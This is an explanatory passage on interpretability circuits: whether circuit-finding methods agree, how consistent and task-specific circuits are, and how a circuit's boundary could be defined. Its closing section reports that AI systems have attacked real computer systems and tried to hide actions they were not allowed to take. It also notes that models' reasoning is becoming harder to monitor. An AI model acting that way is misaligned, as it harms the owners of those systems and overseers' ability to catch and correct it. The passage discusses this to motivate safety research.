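Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For a circuit, an obvious alternative is one found by the same method in an untrained model, or for a task the model has no reason to do. Pruning has already failed the second kind of test in sparse models, where it produced a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense task.

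Methods for finding circuits also disagree in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. One was RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons. The other, EAP-IG, estimates the effect of replacing a part's activation with its activation on a swapped input. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the score, averaged over several points between the two inputs.

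Li and Subramani measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of nodes in both by the number in at least one of them. With heads and MLP layers as nodes, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, so it is risky to compare published circuits unless the researchers used the same method.

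### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit could be faithful and necessary and still reveal nothing about its task. Removing a language model's first MLP layer would probably make the model fail at arithmetic, but it would fail at everything else too. Li and Subramani therefore also tested whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that mostly the same nodes matter on every example of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms performance on that task more than on others.

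Their tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated effect. The task's circuit *S* consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these lists. If *C*ᵢ is the list for example *i*, consistency is the average of

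|*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

To test specificity, they removed each task's circuit in turn and measured accuracy on all six tasks. A task's specificity gap is the drop in its accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus its average drop when another task's circuit is removed.

| Nodes | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
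| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. Li and Subramani first used zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. In one model, Gemma 2 2B, they also tried sparse autoencoder features as nodes. The resulting circuits were about as specific as those of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

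Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because each node is a whole attention head or MLP layer. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 of these, so the top 10% is 23 nodes. In the EAP-IG circuits of the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the nodes were MLP layers, and each model has only 26 MLP layers. A circuit of 23 nodes would contain at least 21 of them, so two such circuits would almost inevitably overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 nodes were common to all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the start of the text, as heads often do when they contribute nothing. The other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task.

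These results are therefore more damaging to circuits that treat an MLP layer as one node than to circuits of heads. But they do weaken the common argument that two tasks share an algorithm because their circuits overlap. An overlap like the 78% that Merullo and colleagues found could also come from general-purpose heads that every task needs.

Li and Subramani also looked at the nodes that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. For five of the six tasks, removing these nodes harmed performance on other tasks at least as much as on the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

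The low consistency of neurons probably reflects differences between the examples and the size of the circuits, rather than a failure of the circuit idea. Two science questions may need different facts, and neurons are small enough units for those facts to involve different ones. Consistency was higher for the colour questions and Boolean logic, whose examples probably resemble one another more. The circuits were also very large. The models have at least 229,000 neurons, so even the smallest lists that Li and Subramani tried, the top 1%, had more than 2,000 neurons for each example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject-verb agreement. The most important neurons may well recur from example to example while the thousands ranked below them vary.

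In the same study, removing the neurons in the indirect-object circuit didn't change accuracy on that task at all, although the method had ranked those neurons as important. A list of nodes with high estimated effects is therefore only a candidate circuit until someone removes the nodes to test whether they are necessary.

### Recurrence across training and size

If circuits were universal, as Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, finding the same one in many models would be further evidence that it is real. The best example is still the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues found in models of many sizes, though not in those with a single layer. But they identified induction heads by what they do, and two circuits with different edges can produce the same behaviour. The evidence shows that many models learn to continue repeated sequences, but not that they always use the same circuit.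 Merullo and colleagues came closer to showing a recurring circuit when they found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium has the same classes of head as the one in GPT-2 Small, although the two models belong to one family.

Even when two models learn the same thing, their circuits may not match node for node. In his retrained vision networks, Cammarata found that where a small network has a single neuron for cars, a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. Researchers would count these as the same circuit if they compared broad roles rather than individual nodes, but comparing roles also leaves them more room to see the match they expect.

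There is less evidence about how circuits change during training. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints, throughout pretraining. Consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, so the nodes that matter varied more from example to example. This might mean that the model learns more specialised ways to handle different examples, or simply that early in training it treats them all in the same crude way. Li and Subramani also measured whether the circuits were necessary, but found the result hard to interpret because the model was close to guessing on these tasks for most of its training.

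### A prompt, a task or the whole network

Researchers use "circuit" for things of different scope. An attribution graph describes how a model handles one prompt, the indirect-object circuit describes how it does a task that people chose, and the curve circuit describes weights that apply to every image. *What is a circuit?*, a question on an online forum, similarly distinguishes between how researchers find circuits in practice, by looking for parts associated with a task and ablating them, and the idea of a circuit as a series of operations on features, which doesn't require a task.

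If the task defines the circuit, its boundary depends on decisions that have nothing to do with the model. Adding sentences with a second repeated name brought new edges into the indirect-object circuit, although the weights of GPT-2 Small had not changed. Li and Subramani's choice of threshold also affects which nodes are included. With heads and layers as nodes, they used EAP-IG to list the nodes that matter for each example. The nodes that appear in at least 85% of the lists cover 61% of an average list, and those that appear in every list cover 38.5%. Nothing about the model makes one threshold more correct than another. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit may be better defined as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input. One could do this by scoring each node by the share of examples on which it matters, instead of deciding whether it is in or out.

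Training could also be used to define a circuit's boundary. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units that gradient descent selects. Parts belong to the same circuit if training keeps or discards them together. This would make a circuit a property of the network and its training history, and researchers wouldn't have to choose a task first.

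The essay identifies formally marking off the circuits as the hard part of this picture, though at first that had seemed to be all the picture still needed. The picture's predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious answers seem inconsistent with one another. The essay therefore works backwards from the things that training selects together, and proposes where to look for them and how to recognise them. It describes this proposal as incomplete and concludes that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a neural network consists of.

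Defining a circuit as the parts of a model that change together during training could lead to useful experiments. The boundaries of these circuits may not follow the architecture, since earlier work on the induction circuit found three subcircuits that a model has to learn, two of them inside a single head. To apply the definition, researchers would need checkpoints from throughout training and evidence that parts which change at the same time depend on each other. Two unrelated abilities might improve together only because the training data contain examples of both.

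### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Some of the groups that had done most to develop circuits have turned to other work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had begun to study what models think at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

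Lindsey's reasons include current safety work, which requires researchers to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to do this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that directly examine activations are therefore more urgent.

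AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context influenced its decision. An explanation of how the model handled a single prompt may be enough for this, even if it leaves out most of the network. Predicting how a model will behave in untested situations is harder, because the explanation has to hold for texts other than the ones researchers used to find it.
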